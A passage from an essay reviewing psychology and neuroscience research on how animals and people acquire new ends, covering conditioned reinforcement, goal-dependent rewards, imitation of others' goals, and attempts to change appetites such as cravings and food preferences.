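Rescorla's and Parkinson's experiments measured different things, which may explain why the cue next to the food lost its effect here while Parkinson's rats still worked for such a cue. Rescorla recorded how animals reacted when a cue appeared, whereas Parkinson's rats had to do something to make it appear. According to Rigoli, nobody has tested whether animals will work for the more distant cue after the food has lost its value.

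The evidence is also mixed on whether distant cues are independent of the food. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* cites studies on both sides. The review *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* warns against ruling out a link between the second cue and the original reward.

### How a cue gains and loses value

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a simple rule for how the value of a cue grows:

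new V = old V + α × (R − old V)

V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that comes with it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose food is worth 10 and α is 0.2. The light's value starts at 0. After one pairing with food, it is 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. After the second, it is 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, and after the third, it is 3.6 + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 4.88. Each pairing closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the value gets close to 10 but never reaches it.

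The rule stores a single number for the light, with no record of where that number came from. If someone makes the food sickening while the light is off, the light is still worth 4.88. This fits Parkinson's rats, which went on working for their cue, but not Rescorla's animals, which stopped responding to the visual cue when the food lost its value. They must have remembered that the cue signaled the food. Rigoli thinks that animals learn in both ways at once and that most mathematical models leave out the second.

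The rule also can't explain how the tone gained value. No food came with the tone, so R was 0 and V should have stayed at 0. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, points out that temporal-difference learning can explain it. In this method, the one from the mouse and cheese example, a cue gains value from whatever comes next, including another cue. The first time a tone comes before a light worth 4.88, the tone's value rises to 0.2 × 4.88 ≈ 0.98.

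But the light now comes without food, so it loses a fifth of its value each time and drops to 3.90, then 3.12, then 2.50. Psychologists call this extinction. The tone can gain value only while it is worth less than the light. It reaches about 2.0 after four pairings, but from the sixth pairing on it declines along with the light, and its value will eventually run out unless the food comes back.

Animals stop working for a cue after it has appeared often enough without any inborn reward. In *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice* (Dunn, Williams and Royalty, 1987), pigeons were shown the cue for one of two options during 15-second periods without food, and they then chose that option less often. So a learned reward can last after the food loses its appeal, but usually not for long after the food stops coming. The devaluation tests therefore show that the rats wanted the cue for its own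 sake at the time, but not that they would have gone on wanting it.

Extinction may not erase the value completely. An animal that has stopped reacting to a cue in one cage often reacts again in another cage, or in the same cage some time later. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this, since a cue whose value has fallen to 0.5 should be worth 0.5 everywhere. Rigoli suggests that people's acquired ends might come back in the same way, but nobody has studied this properly. He also cites evidence that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. But their surroundings may keep rewarding those values, so this isn't good evidence that acquired ends last without further reward.

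### Poker chips and banknotes

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees would then lift a weight to earn chips, and they worked about as hard for chips as for grapes. They preferred chips that bought grapes to brass ones that bought nothing. When offered a food chip and a water chip, they tended to take the one for whichever they were short of.

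This last result suggests that the chimpanzees valued the chips mainly as a means to other things. An animal that wanted chips for their own sake would have had no reason to change its choice when thirsty. Wolfe's experiment shows that chimpanzees can use something like money, but it didn't test whether they would keep earning chips after losing their taste for everything the chips could buy.

B. F. Skinner thought money was special because it is paired with so many different rewards. A cue paired only with food should lose its appeal after a meal, but people nearly always lack something that money can buy. Skinner called such a cue a generalised reinforcer, and thought praise and good marks worked the same way. The theory is plausible, but Rigoli reports that experiments have given it modest support at best. He suggests instead that a cue becomes more valuable when it leads to reward in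 many different settings, as when someone spends the same coins in several towns. He admits that nobody has tested this systematically either.

A devaluation test is hard to run on money, because it would mean making everything money buys worthless. Withdrawing the currency would be a different test, closer to extinction. When a government abolishes a banknote, people hurry to exchange it, and few besides collectors would work for one afterwards. This suggests most people don't want the notes themselves. A millionaire who works late to earn money he will never spend might be a better example of wanting money as an end, but he might also want to beat his rivals.

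Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to confuse means with ends because it saves thought. A chess player can't work through every possible continuation of a game, and a hunter probably faced problems that were just as complicated. If something nearly always leads to food, an animal can pursue it without working out each time how the food will follow. But the animal may sometimes pursue it when it's useless, like the rats that worked for a cue to sugar they could no longer stand.

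### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adults' motives often become independent of whatever first produced them. He called this functional autonomy, and compared a mature motive to a tree that no longer gets nourishment from the seed it grew from. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after retiring with plenty of money. A craftsman may be unable to bring himself to do shoddy work, even if it would pay just as well.

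This claim goes further than Parkinson's experiment supports. The rats wanted the cue for a while after the sugar had become repellent, whereas the sailor's longing is supposed to last for decades without the motives that started it. If ordinary extinction applied to him, he should gradually stop caring about the sea.

Allport's evidence was mostly examples like these. He also cited rats that kept scratching their ears long after an irritant was gone, but they may have scratched out of habit, without wanting anything.

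It is hard to be sure that the old motives have gone. The sailor may miss his shipmates, or the respect he had on board. The woman who plays through old chess games alone still gets puzzles to solve and a chance to improve, which may be inborn rewards. Rare rewards can also keep a behaviour going for a long time. Animals that got food only now and then persist longer when it stops than animals that got it every time, so an occasional compliment might be enough to keep a craftsman going.

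A convincing example of functional autonomy would be someone who kept up an activity for years without getting any company, respect, novelty or sense of progress from it. Most people would give it up, and if someone didn't, we would still have to rule out that they continued out of habit or to avoid anxiety. Allport was probably right that people no longer think about the original reason for many of the things they want, but an inborn reward could still support those desires.

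### Taking over other people's ends

Conditioned reinforcement works only if the new thing occurs together with something the animal already values. Rigoli proposes that people can also come to want something for its own sake just by seeing someone else pursue it, which he calls imitative incentive learning. For example, a boy who sees his sister searching for green bottle tops might start to want them himself, even though neither of them has ever been rewarded for finding one.

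This differs from what psychologists call goal contagion. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, people read a story about someone trying to earn money. Those who already cared about money then pursued it more, but those who didn't were unaffected. The story seems to have activated an end that some readers already had. Rigoli admits that this counts slightly against his proposal, because on his account the uninterested readers should have become interested. He also cites a meta-analysis that found the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive.

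Several other experiments look more promising at first. In 1961 Albert Bandura and his colleagues let children watch an adult attack a large doll, and many later attacked it too, although nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli suggests that the children had adopted the aim of damaging the doll. But they may only have learned that hitting the doll was allowed, and found that they enjoyed it.

In a 2015 study by Garvert and colleagues, people chose between a small payment soon and a larger one later. They then made the same kind of choice for a partner and learned after each one what the partner would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. The partner's agreement may have acted as a reward, however, in which case this was ordinary conditioned reinforcement. In a 2020 experiment by Najar and colleagues, which avoided such feedback,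 people chose between symbols that paid money with different probabilities, and came to favour symbols they had seen somebody else choose. But seeing someone choose a symbol can be a good reason to think it pays well, so this isn't evidence that people came to want something new for its own sake either.

Rigoli relies most on a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first the children did no better at a task when they got a plastic disc for each correct answer. They then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing to earn them. Afterwards the first group did better at the task when they got discs. These children never exchanged the discs for anything, and they did nothing while watching that could have been rewarded.

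This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A small child who sees others getting discs may assume that discs are good for something, or may just want what the others have. Not being left out could be an inborn reward, and then the disc would be a means to it. Ruling this out would require a version of the devaluation test. For example, experimenters could let the children find out that the others had thrown their discs away, and then see whether the children still worked for discs.

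*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) uses both kinds of learning to explain how a society gives its members their ends. In its example, a lord in medieval France punishes a serf for disobedience, and through conditioned reinforcement the serf comes to treat obedience as good in itself. He can also learn this by watching the lord punish someone else, or from stories such as Little Red Riding Hood, which show what happens to people who aren't careful. He may also adopt obedience as an end because he sees his neighbours obeying.

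If the feudal system breaks down, obedience no longer brings the same rewards, and this pushes people towards new values. But they still imitate neighbours who hold the old ones, which slows the change. Rigoli and Lennon add that people are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them, has high status or is good at what they are doing, and conjecture that we adopt ends from the same kinds of people. The theory explains why values might change more slowly than laws, but it assumes that imitative incentive learning occurs, which experiments haven't yet established.

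### Chilli and coloured corn

Chilli contains capsaicin, which activates the same nerve endings as painful heat, and small children dislike it. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Rozin studied how people in a village in the Mexican highlands come to like it. Parents gave young children food with a little chilli in it and didn't force them to eat more. By about five to eight, most children added it to their food themselves. Adults who eat chilli are slightly less sensitive to it, but they still feel the burn, and many say the burn is what they like.

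The village dogs and pigs ate scraps with chilli in them every day, but when Rozin gave them a choice, they picked plain food. He and his colleagues also tried to make rats like chilli, by feeding some of them spicy food for months and by pairing the taste with recovery from illness. Some procedures weakened the rats' aversion, but none produced a liking comparable to people's. It seems that neither repeated exposure to chilli nor eating it with food is enough to create the liking, since the dogs and pigs had experienced both.

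Rozin thought people enjoy chilli partly because their bodies react as if they were in danger, though they know they are safe, as on a roller coaster. Other people's example probably matters too, since the village children saw older people they admired enjoy eating chilli.

Some other animals can also learn to like spicy food. Rozin and Kennel reported in 1983 that two captive chimpanzees had come to prefer spicy crackers. Bennett Galef found in 1989 that rats became much more willing to eat food with cayenne pepper after they had met other rats that had just eaten it. A lack of such contact may explain why the rats in Rozin's laboratory didn't learn to like spicy food.

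Wild monkeys also change what they eat to match their neighbours. Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013) gave four groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa two trays of corn, one pink and one blue. In each group, the researchers made one colour taste bitter until the monkeys avoided it, then offered both colours without the bitter taste. Of 27 infants too young to have been trained, 26 ate only the colour their group preferred. Ten males later moved to a group with the opposite preference, and nine switched to the local colour at once. The exception took over the top rank in his new group.

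These males gave up a preference they had formed through their own experience, but that doesn't mean they acquired a new end. They all wanted corn that tasted good, and a newcomer who sees everybody avoiding the blue corn may conclude that it is bad here. He has then learned something about which corn to eat, like a tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue.

Conditioned reinforcement also occurs in other animals, and the best evidence for it comes from rats. Monkeys and rats also learn from others what to eat. People seem to differ from other animals mainly in how far the things they learn to want can be from the original reward, and in how many others they can learn from. A chimpanzee has to be able to exchange its chip for a grape before long, whereas a person may spend years on a doctorate because of a scientist she has only read about.

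People can also pursue ends as abstract as respecting tradition. Rigoli imagines someone who gets approval for going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents. The person works out what these have in common, then pursues tradition in situations where nobody has praised him for it. Rigoli calls this account of how people do it speculative. There's no evidence that other animals do it.

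### Can the inborn drives stay fixed?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people's desires change throughout life while their reward function, in the strict sense, stays the same. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning processes. One learns facts. If you learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, you know more but want the same things. The other updates desires according to inborn rewards. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you will want to do it again, and if you become depressed and stop enjoying it, you may lose the desire. Proving the Riemann hypothesis isn't an inborn reward, but Byrnes guesses that curiosity and the wish to be admired make mathematicians want to do it.

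Byrnes can accept the results of Parkinson's experiment. On his view, the rats had learned to want the cue, and they still wanted it because they had not yet experienced it enough without a reward. Someone who uses the broad sense of "reward function" would say that the rats' reward function had changed, but would also expect them to press the lever, so more devaluation tests of this kind won't settle which description is better.

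Extinction looks like a better test, since a desire that depends on inborn rewards should fade when they stop, though Byrnes allows for exceptions. He argues that people learn compassion from being with other people, and that the brain stops updating what it has learned when nobody is there. This would explain why someone can care about strangers he will never meet without gradually learning that their suffering doesn't affect him. If learning can pause like this, a desire might last for decades without any reward and still have come from a fixed reward function, so Allport could be right about the sailor without Byrnes being wrong.

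It would be more informative to find out whether an acquired end can make people value new things, because that is the role of inborn rewards in the strict sense. Ordinary acquired rewards can do this only for a while, as the example of the tone and the light shows. If an acquired end could do it for years without support from any inborn reward, it would be filling the same role, and it would be hard to maintain that the original set of rewards had stayed fixed.

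Chilli would be a good test case because people dislike the burn at first. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar flavour, put capsaicin on their tongues shortly afterwards, with no meal and no company, and see whether they came to like the flavour. If this worked only in people who already liked chilli, the burn would have become rewarding enough to make them like a new flavour. A defender of fixed drives could reply that the burn was rewarding only because they associated it with meals and company. In that case, if researchers kept giving the burn without either, it should gradually stop making new flavours attractive. If it still worked after hundreds of trials, and drugs that block the body's own painkillers made no difference, the simplest explanation would be that an inborn dislike had turned into a liking.

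## Can a person make an arbitrary outcome rewarding by deciding to?

A rat will work for a light only after seeing it precede food many times, but a person who reads that a meaningless picture is the goal can start learning from it seconds later. The picture is then a goal-dependent reward, meaning it is rewarding only because it matches a goal the person has adopted. If people can create such rewards at will, they depend much less on inborn ones than rat experiments suggest.

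### A picture seen once

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested this by scanning the brains of 32 volunteers (average age about 26) as they learned by trial and error which choices tended to turn out well. In some parts of the experiment, a good result earned a point. In others, it produced a fractal, an abstract pattern. Just before each choice, the researchers showed the volunteers new fractals and told them which one was the goal. The fractals changed from trial to trial, so none could gain value from being repeatedly paired with something good.

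The volunteers learned from the fractals, though less well than from points. Brain circuits that rely on dopamine responded to a goal fractal much as they did to a point. Their signals resembled the error from which the mouse learned the value of a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, this signal was not statistically significant for fractals, although a whole-brain comparison found no difference between fractals and points. The study had usable scans from fewer than 30 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. The scanner also measures blood flow rather than dopamine.

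The link to executive function (the ability to keep instructions in mind and act on them) is more tentative. When areas at the front of the brain responded more strongly to the announcement of a goal, the later reward signals were more reliable. *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, an early draft of the paper, also reports that people who did well on a separate test of executive function learned better from goals in particular.

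*Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes two larger online experiments that complicate this. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would get 33% right. In the first experiment, the goal fractal changed on every trial, and the 90 students got 65% right, compared with 79% when they earned points. In the second, 93 other students had the same goal fractal throughout and got 76% right, compared with 79% for points. Students with better working memory, which holds a few items for immediate use, learned faster, but in the first experiment this was about as true for points as for fractals. Working memory may therefore help with any task of this kind, rather than specifically with turning goals into rewards.

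The students also pressed a key to "collect" each goal they achieved, and they rarely collected the wrong picture. So they learned less from the fractals even though they nearly always recognised them. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how rewarding it had felt to get a point at 3.60 out of 5 on average, and the goal fractal at 3.41. The points were not worth much, since the students took part for course credit. The experiments therefore compare an unfamiliar arbitrary reward with a familiar one, and the gap between them is small once the unfamiliar one stops changing.

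People can aim for an outcome that normally means failure. In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins told 90 people that "+0", not "+1", was the goal in some blocks of trials. Participants chose the right key 77% of the time in those blocks, compared with 83% when "+1" was the goal, and the gap narrowed as each block went on.

But the same experiment raises a doubt about whether reward was involved. Pan and her colleagues compared two explanations of how people learned. Both included working memory, which lets someone remember that the left key worked for a certain picture. One added ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other added a habit process, in which pressing a key for a picture makes the person more likely to press it again, whether or not it was correct. The second explanation fitted better, because people repeated their mistakes more than reinforcement learning predicts.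 A student might then learn that the left key produces the goal in the same way that she learns which bus goes to the station. Her choices alone wouldn't show that reaching the goal was rewarding, so the scans are an important part of the evidence.

### What a new goal costs

Someone picking chanterelles for the first time has to compare each mushroom with a photograph. After a few trips, she just looks for the right yellow. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) proposes that people simplify other goals in a similar way. At first, a person holds the goal in working memory and checks each outcome against it, which takes up capacity she also needs for learning which actions succeed. With consistent practice, she finds a short rule, such as "yellow counts as 1 and anything else as 0", and stores it in long-term memory. This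 frees her working memory for the task itself. The paper calls this "reward function compression", using "reward function" in the broad sense.

Their first experiment, with 54 students in the analysis, varied the number of goals. Each block of 72 trials had one, two, three or four pairs of fractals, with one goal in each pair. Only one pair mattered on each trial, and the students saw it labelled just beforehand, so they never had to remember more than one pair. They still learned less as the number of pairs rose, and even with a single pair they learned less than they did from points. They were equally good at collecting the goals in every block. If they had simply checked each outcome against the current goal, and doing so took no mental effort, the other goals in the block shouldn't have affected their learning. Molinaro and Collins infer that the students were trying to find one rule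 that covered all the goals in a block.

More pairs also meant that each pair came up less often, which could explain the result without any compression. The second experiment, with 51 people in the analysis, removed this difference. Every block had eight figures, which combined two shapes, two colours and two kinds of fill. In the easy blocks, one feature identified the four goals. For example, the goals might be all the full figures. In the hard blocks, the goals might be a full orange cross, a full green circle, an empty green cross and an empty orange circle. Knowing that a figure is full doesn't help here, because only two of the four full figures are goals. The same is true of colour and shape, so a person has to check all three features. People learned better in the easy blocks, although both kinds of block had the same number of goals and showed them equally often.

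In a further experiment, repeating a goal had little effect by itself on how well people learned. People got 66% right with goal fractals that came back on 75% of the relevant trials, 61% with those that came back on 50%, and 64% with those that came back on 25%. Learning did not improve steadily with repetition, which it should have done if each repetition had made a goal a little more rewarding.

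The idea that the rule moves into long-term memory is less certain, because Molinaro and Collins infer it mainly from speed. Students tended to learn better in the conditions where they collected their goals more quickly, which could mean that recognising a goal had become automatic and left more capacity for learning. But better learning could also have made them quicker, because a student who already knows the right key expects the goal to appear and has her finger ready.

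Compression explains why some goals are easier to pursue than others, but not why anyone cares about them. It does suggest that deciding to make an outcome rewarding works less well when it is hard to tell whether the outcome has happened. Someone can sincerely adopt the goal of being a good neighbour and still have trouble telling whether what they did this afternoon counted, whereas they can easily tell whether they walked ten thousand steps today.

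### Inventing goals

The students did not choose their fractals, but people outside the laboratory make up their own goals. Gareth Wild, a British man, spent six years parking in every space of his supermarket's car park because he had decided to. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) take this example from the psychologists Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, and try to describe such goals exactly.

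Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each person to invent a single-player game. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short computer program that scores what the player does. A program might give a point for every ball that lands in the bin, or only for a block that the player throws from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything.

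People built these games mostly from familiar parts. The five most common, such as throwing something or having it land somewhere, made up almost half of all parts used. But half of the 126 different parts appeared only once. Common sense also limited what people invented. A few people threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

The researchers then had a computer generate new games. A hundred people rated some of these alongside games made by people, without knowing which were which. Computer-made games that were similar in kind to a human game got about the same ratings as the human ones. Raters found the more unusual ones less human-like and less fun to play.

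This shows that people can invent and state a very wide range of reward functions, but they can state one without finding its score rewarding. A computer can score a dull game as easily as a good one. The raters clearly preferred some games to others, so people's existing tastes seem to affect which invented goals they would want to pursue.

Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz argue in *In Praise of Folly* (2024) that even silly goals are useful, because a goal gives people a problem to think about. A child who wants to build a truck that carries trucks has to think about ramps and wheels, and may learn something she wouldn't have learned otherwise. That knowledge stays useful after she loses interest in the truck. In an earlier study, Chu and Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds chose needlessly hard ways to fetch or find things when they were playing, even though they knew the easy way and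 used it when they just had to get the job done. If odd goals do help people learn, evolution may have favoured a general readiness to adopt them, much as it favoured curiosity. The readiness would then be inborn, even though the particular goals are not.

### Wanting to win for an hour

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the fullest account of how someone can adopt a goal by choice. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he distinguishes two reasons for playing. An achievement player wants to win, perhaps for the prize or the glory. A striving player wants the struggle and adopts the goal of winning in order to have it, as a climber might aim for a summit for the sake of the climb, even if a cable car goes there. In ordinary life the order is usually reversed, and people accept a struggle because they want the result.

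To show that striving play exists, Nguyen points to what he calls "stupid games", in which the best part is failing. In Twister, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until they fall over. Falling is funny only if they were really trying to stay up, so a player who wants the fun has to want to stay up for a while. She doesn't care about staying up before or after the game, so Nguyen calls it a "disposable" end.

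Many players probably do care, briefly, about winning, even though they took up that goal on purpose a few minutes earlier. Some sulk when they lose, which people who were only acting as if they wanted to win wouldn't usually do. But players take up the goal because playing is fun, and they didn't decide to find the fun rewarding. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) similarly divides motivation into a phase of choosing a goal and a phase of pursuing it, and suggests that the brain values things quite differently in each. A player could then choose a game because she expects to enjoy it, but judge every move by whether it helps her win.

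Sometimes people don't drop a goal they have adopted. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases in which someone gradually replaces rich values with a simple measure, as when a person who took up walking for her health begins to care mainly about her step count. Molinaro and Collins suggest that compression helps explain this, because simple measures take little effort to apply. This is plausible, but their experiments, in which people learned key presses for fractals, didn't test whether an adopted goal can displace something a person already values.

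### Do they want the picture itself?

Rigoli doubts that laboratory tasks show people acquiring new ends. Like his volunteer with the coloured words, someone who learns to produce a purple fractal may only want to feel capable or to please the experimenter. The fractal would then be a means, valued as a sign that she is doing well. The reward signals in the scans don't settle this, because good news can also produce a reward signal, and the fractal is good news for someone who wants to do well.

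An experiment could test whether the person wants the goal fractal itself by sometimes showing it through an obvious lottery, when she hasn't pressed anything. The lucky fractal should be about as rewarding as one she earned if she wants the fractal itself, but should give her little or no reward if she wants to feel capable or to please somebody.

The opposing view is that nothing in the reward function has changed, even if people do care about the fractal. Consider this rule:

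R(outcome, goal) = 1 if the outcome matches the goal, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose the goal is purple on one trial and orange on the next. The reward for purple drops from 1 to 0, so the reward function has changed if we define it over outcomes alone. But if we define it over both the outcome and the goal, it has stayed the same, because it always rewards a match with the current goal. Similarly, a fixed rule about thirst covers both the first glass of water and the fifth.

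As with the list of inborn rewards, we can call any reward function fixed if we add inputs freely. A man who loves opera on weekdays and hates it on Sundays has a fixed reward function if the day of the week is one of its inputs. But the rule above has only two inputs, and it predicts that a goal is rewarding while the person holds it and stops being rewarding when they drop it. It also predicts that all goals are equally rewarding if the person can recognise them equally well.

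Nguyen's disposable ends give the same result in both tests below, because a striving player also cares about winning only while playing.

| What the person has acquired | A goal picture appears by luck while the goal is in force | The picture appears after she has dropped the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: the picture is a sign of ability or approval | little or no reward | no reward |
| A disposable end, or a fixed rule that rewards a match | reward | no reward |
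| A lasting new end | reward | reward |

These two tests therefore couldn't distinguish someone who has a new end for an hour from someone who has an old rule with a new input. Her reward function changes with each goal she adopts in the broad sense of the term, but it can stay the same in the strict sense.

### Is a match with the goal enough?

Some results suggest that earlier goals still affect people after the goal changes, which the simple rule doesn't predict. In another of Molinaro and Collins's experiments, the same picture was sometimes the goal and sometimes the nongoal. Only the current label mattered, but people got 55% right with these pictures and 62% with pictures that always had the same label. The rule could still hold if people were applying it to worse information. They may have found it harder to tell whether they had succeeded, and they did make more mistakes in collecting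 these goals.

People who had the same goal fractal throughout an experiment also came to like it. They had no preference at first, but by the end they rated it 0.65 points above the nongoal on a five-point scale. The fixed rule can explain this too if it includes conditioned reinforcement, because the picture came with every match. Some people may also have rated it higher because they guessed the researchers expected it. Researchers would have to offer the pictures again weeks later to find out whether people still valued the goal fractal for its own sake.

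There is better evidence that matching the goal isn't the only thing that counts. In most research on decisions, people look for the best option, so the one they like most is also the one that fits the task. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. People's choices and brain activity then depended mainly on how well an option fitted the task, but there were also separate signals of how rewarding they expected each option to be. Similarly, someone looking for the worst dish on a menu can be pleased to find it without wanting to eat it.

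The rule may therefore need a second term for what an outcome is usually worth. Suppose that a match with the goal is worth 1 and a point always adds 0.2, even when it isn't the goal. When "+1" is the goal, success gives 1.2 and failure gives 0, a difference of 1.2. When "+0" is the goal, success gives 1 and failure gives 0.2, a difference of only 0.8. A person would then have a weaker signal to learn from, which might be why people in Pan's experiment did worse when they aimed for "+0". Pan and her colleagues instead suggest that people have less working memory to spare when they pursue such a strange goal, and both explanations could be true.

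If an outcome were rewarding just because it matched a goal, and people could adopt any goal they liked, a rewarding life would be very easy to have. You could spend all afternoon deciding to tap your finger and then tapping it. People do sometimes write a finished chore on a list so that they can cross it off, but the pleasure is small. So either meeting a goal is more rewarding when the goal is difficult or already matters to the person, or people can't fully adopt a goal just by deciding to. If the first is true, reward again depends partly on the wish to feel capable, which tapping a finger doesn't satisfy.

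We can't learn much about the second possibility from these experiments, because the researchers chose the goals. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their goals were simple and came with instructions, and they want studies of goals that people set for themselves. The students decided to cooperate, but they gave up very little by doing so. A harder test would let people choose their own fractal, then offer them a few cents each time they gave up a chance to see it. If they took the money every time, the fractal would be a reward only in the sense that they could learn from it when nothing else was at stake.

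### Do other animals set themselves goals?

Molinaro and Collins write that only humans have so far shown this kind of flexibility. Animal play is the obvious place to look for a counterexample. In a 2022 study, Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to food, with small wooden balls on either side. Many left the path to roll the balls, and one did so 117 times. Another 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour didn't. They later preferred the first colour, even when neither chamber contained balls.

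This is good evidence that bees find rolling balls rewarding, but not that a bee can make something rewarding by adopting it as a goal. An inborn reward for handling objects would explain why the bees all did much the same thing, and it might also explain why Harlow's monkeys worked on their puzzles. To match the students, a bee would have to find it rewarding to roll the ball onto a blue patch one day and a yellow patch the next, without sugar causing the change.

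Rats came closer in a 2019 study by Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues, who taught them to play hide-and-seek with a person. A rat had to seek if it started in a closed box and hide if it started in an open one. Each round ended with tickling and a chance to romp, but no food. Hiding rats stayed quiet and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones. After the person found them, they often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling. So the same rat pursued different aims depending on its role, and seems to have enjoyed the game as well as the tickling. But it learned each role over many rewarded rounds, whereas the students needed only a label.

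It is hard to compare people and rats fairly, because a researcher can't tell a rat that a picture is its goal. She has to train it, probably with food, to understand a label that marks the picture as the goal. The label then becomes a cue for food, so if the rat goes on to treat the picture as a goal, the result looks like conditioned reinforcement.

Researchers could partly get around this by using animals that can learn a general matching rule. Hooded crows, for example, can learn to choose the card that matches a sample and then apply the rule to new cards. A researcher could show such a crow a new picture and let it peck one of three keys, only one of which produces the same picture again. If the crow learned which key to peck without getting food during the test, it would have learned from a picture that became its goal only a moment earlier. A critic would say that matching was valuable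 to the crow only because it used to bring food.

A few apes have learned enough language to follow instructions. The bonobo Kanzi correctly carried out roughly 70% of 660 spoken requests, many of them for odd things he was unlikely to have practised. But an ape can carry out a request without finding the result rewarding, so researchers would still have to check whether it learned from a picture after being told that the picture was its goal.

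The critic's objection about the crow applies to the students as well. Before they saw their first fractal, they had spent well over ten years getting marks and praise for doing what a teacher asked. Meeting a goal set by someone else may have become rewarding to them through ordinary conditioned reinforcement. If so, they could treat a new picture as a reward at once because they had practised on thousands of other goals. A crow with a few months of training would then be a poor comparison.

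## How far can people change their appetites and tastes on purpose?

A student who adopts a purple fractal as her goal for a few minutes gives up almost nothing. Dieters and smokers who want to quit attempt something harder, because they want to get rid of a lasting desire. They can change how often they encounter what they want, how they think about it, or the state of their bodies. They can also leave the desire unchanged and arrange their lives so they don't act on it.

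To tell whether any of this works, we have to distinguish between behaviour, wanting and liking. A man who hasn't smoked for a year may still want a cigarette every morning, whether or not he would enjoy it. Many studies measure only behaviour or rely on what people say they feel.

### Eating less of something

People who eat less salt gradually come to prefer less of it. Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman reported in 1982 that young adults who had kept to a low-salt diet for five months preferred less salt in their soup and crackers than they had before the diet.

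The liking for sweetness seems harder to change. In a 2025 trial by Čad and colleagues, three groups totaling 180 adults ate few sweet foods, a normal number, or many for six months. At the end, the groups liked sweet tastes about equally, and people then drifted back to eating about as much sweet food as before. In a smaller 2016 study, Wise and colleagues had people cut down on sugar for three months. The same pudding came to taste sweeter to them, but no more or less pleasant.

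Exposure can weaken a fear much faster. In 1989 the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst described 20 people with phobias who had each spent one session of about two hours gradually approaching what they feared. About four years later, 90% of them were still much better. They had wanted to lose their fear and mostly did, though someone who can now pick up a spider may still not like spiders.

Dieters also get hungrier as they lose weight. In 2016, Polidori and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in patients with diabetes whose medicine made them lose sugar in their urine. The patients lost weight without dieting, and for every kilogram they lost, their appetite rose by about 100 calories a day. By that estimate, someone who has lost 5 kg wants about 500 more calories a day than before, while her smaller body needs fewer. In 2011, Sumithran and colleagues found that a year after losing about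 13 kg on a strict diet, people were still hungrier than before they started.

Dieting can weaken cravings for particular foods, even though it may increase appetite overall. Martin and colleagues (2011) followed 270 adults for two years on either a low-carbohydrate or a low-fat diet. People tended to lose some of their craving for the foods their diet restricted, so the low-carbohydrate group craved bread and pasta less.

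Hunger seems to make most people who lose weight regain it. In *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, West, Scragg and colleagues (2026) calculated that, on average, people on diet and exercise programmes lost 5.1 kg and then regained about 0.1 kg a month. At that rate they would return to their original weight 3.9 years after the programme ended, though a small proportion of people keep the weight off.

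### Thinking about it differently

Hedy Kober and colleagues (2010) showed 21 smokers pictures of cigarettes and tempting food while scanning their brains. For some pictures, the smokers thought about how good it would feel to smoke or eat what they saw now. For others, they thought about what would happen if they kept smoking or eating it, such as getting lung cancer or putting on weight. They reported less craving when they thought about the long term, and the ventral striatum, a region that responds to many rewards, was less active. Psychologists call this technique reappraisal.

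Dwelling on the pleasure of a cigarette may raise craving above its usual level, so the difference between the two conditions could exaggerate how much the long-term thoughts helped. Those thoughts also only had to work for a few seconds. Some evidence suggests the technique affects behaviour, at least briefly. Boswell and colleagues (2018) taught it to people in a short session, and those taught it then ate roughly 100 fewer calories than people who hadn't learned it.

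*Regulation of Craving*, a 2026 paper that uses Kober's task, reports that daily smokers light up mainly to relieve craving on 63% of occasions. Cues can also keep producing craving after the drug has stopped being rewarding. A smoker can use reappraisal when a cue appears, but she has to do it again for the next one. I know of no good evidence that practising it for years makes cigarettes unappealing.

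People have also tried to change their personalities. In two 16-week experiments, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed fewer than 300 students, many of whom wanted to become more outgoing, organised or calm. Those who wanted to increase a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over the following months, and they reported more of the matching behaviour. Making specific plans helped, such as "if I'm sitting next to someone new, I'll introduce myself". In a later study of 377 students, Hudson and colleagues (2019) offered weekly challenges of this kind. Accepting a challenge helped students change only if they completed it.

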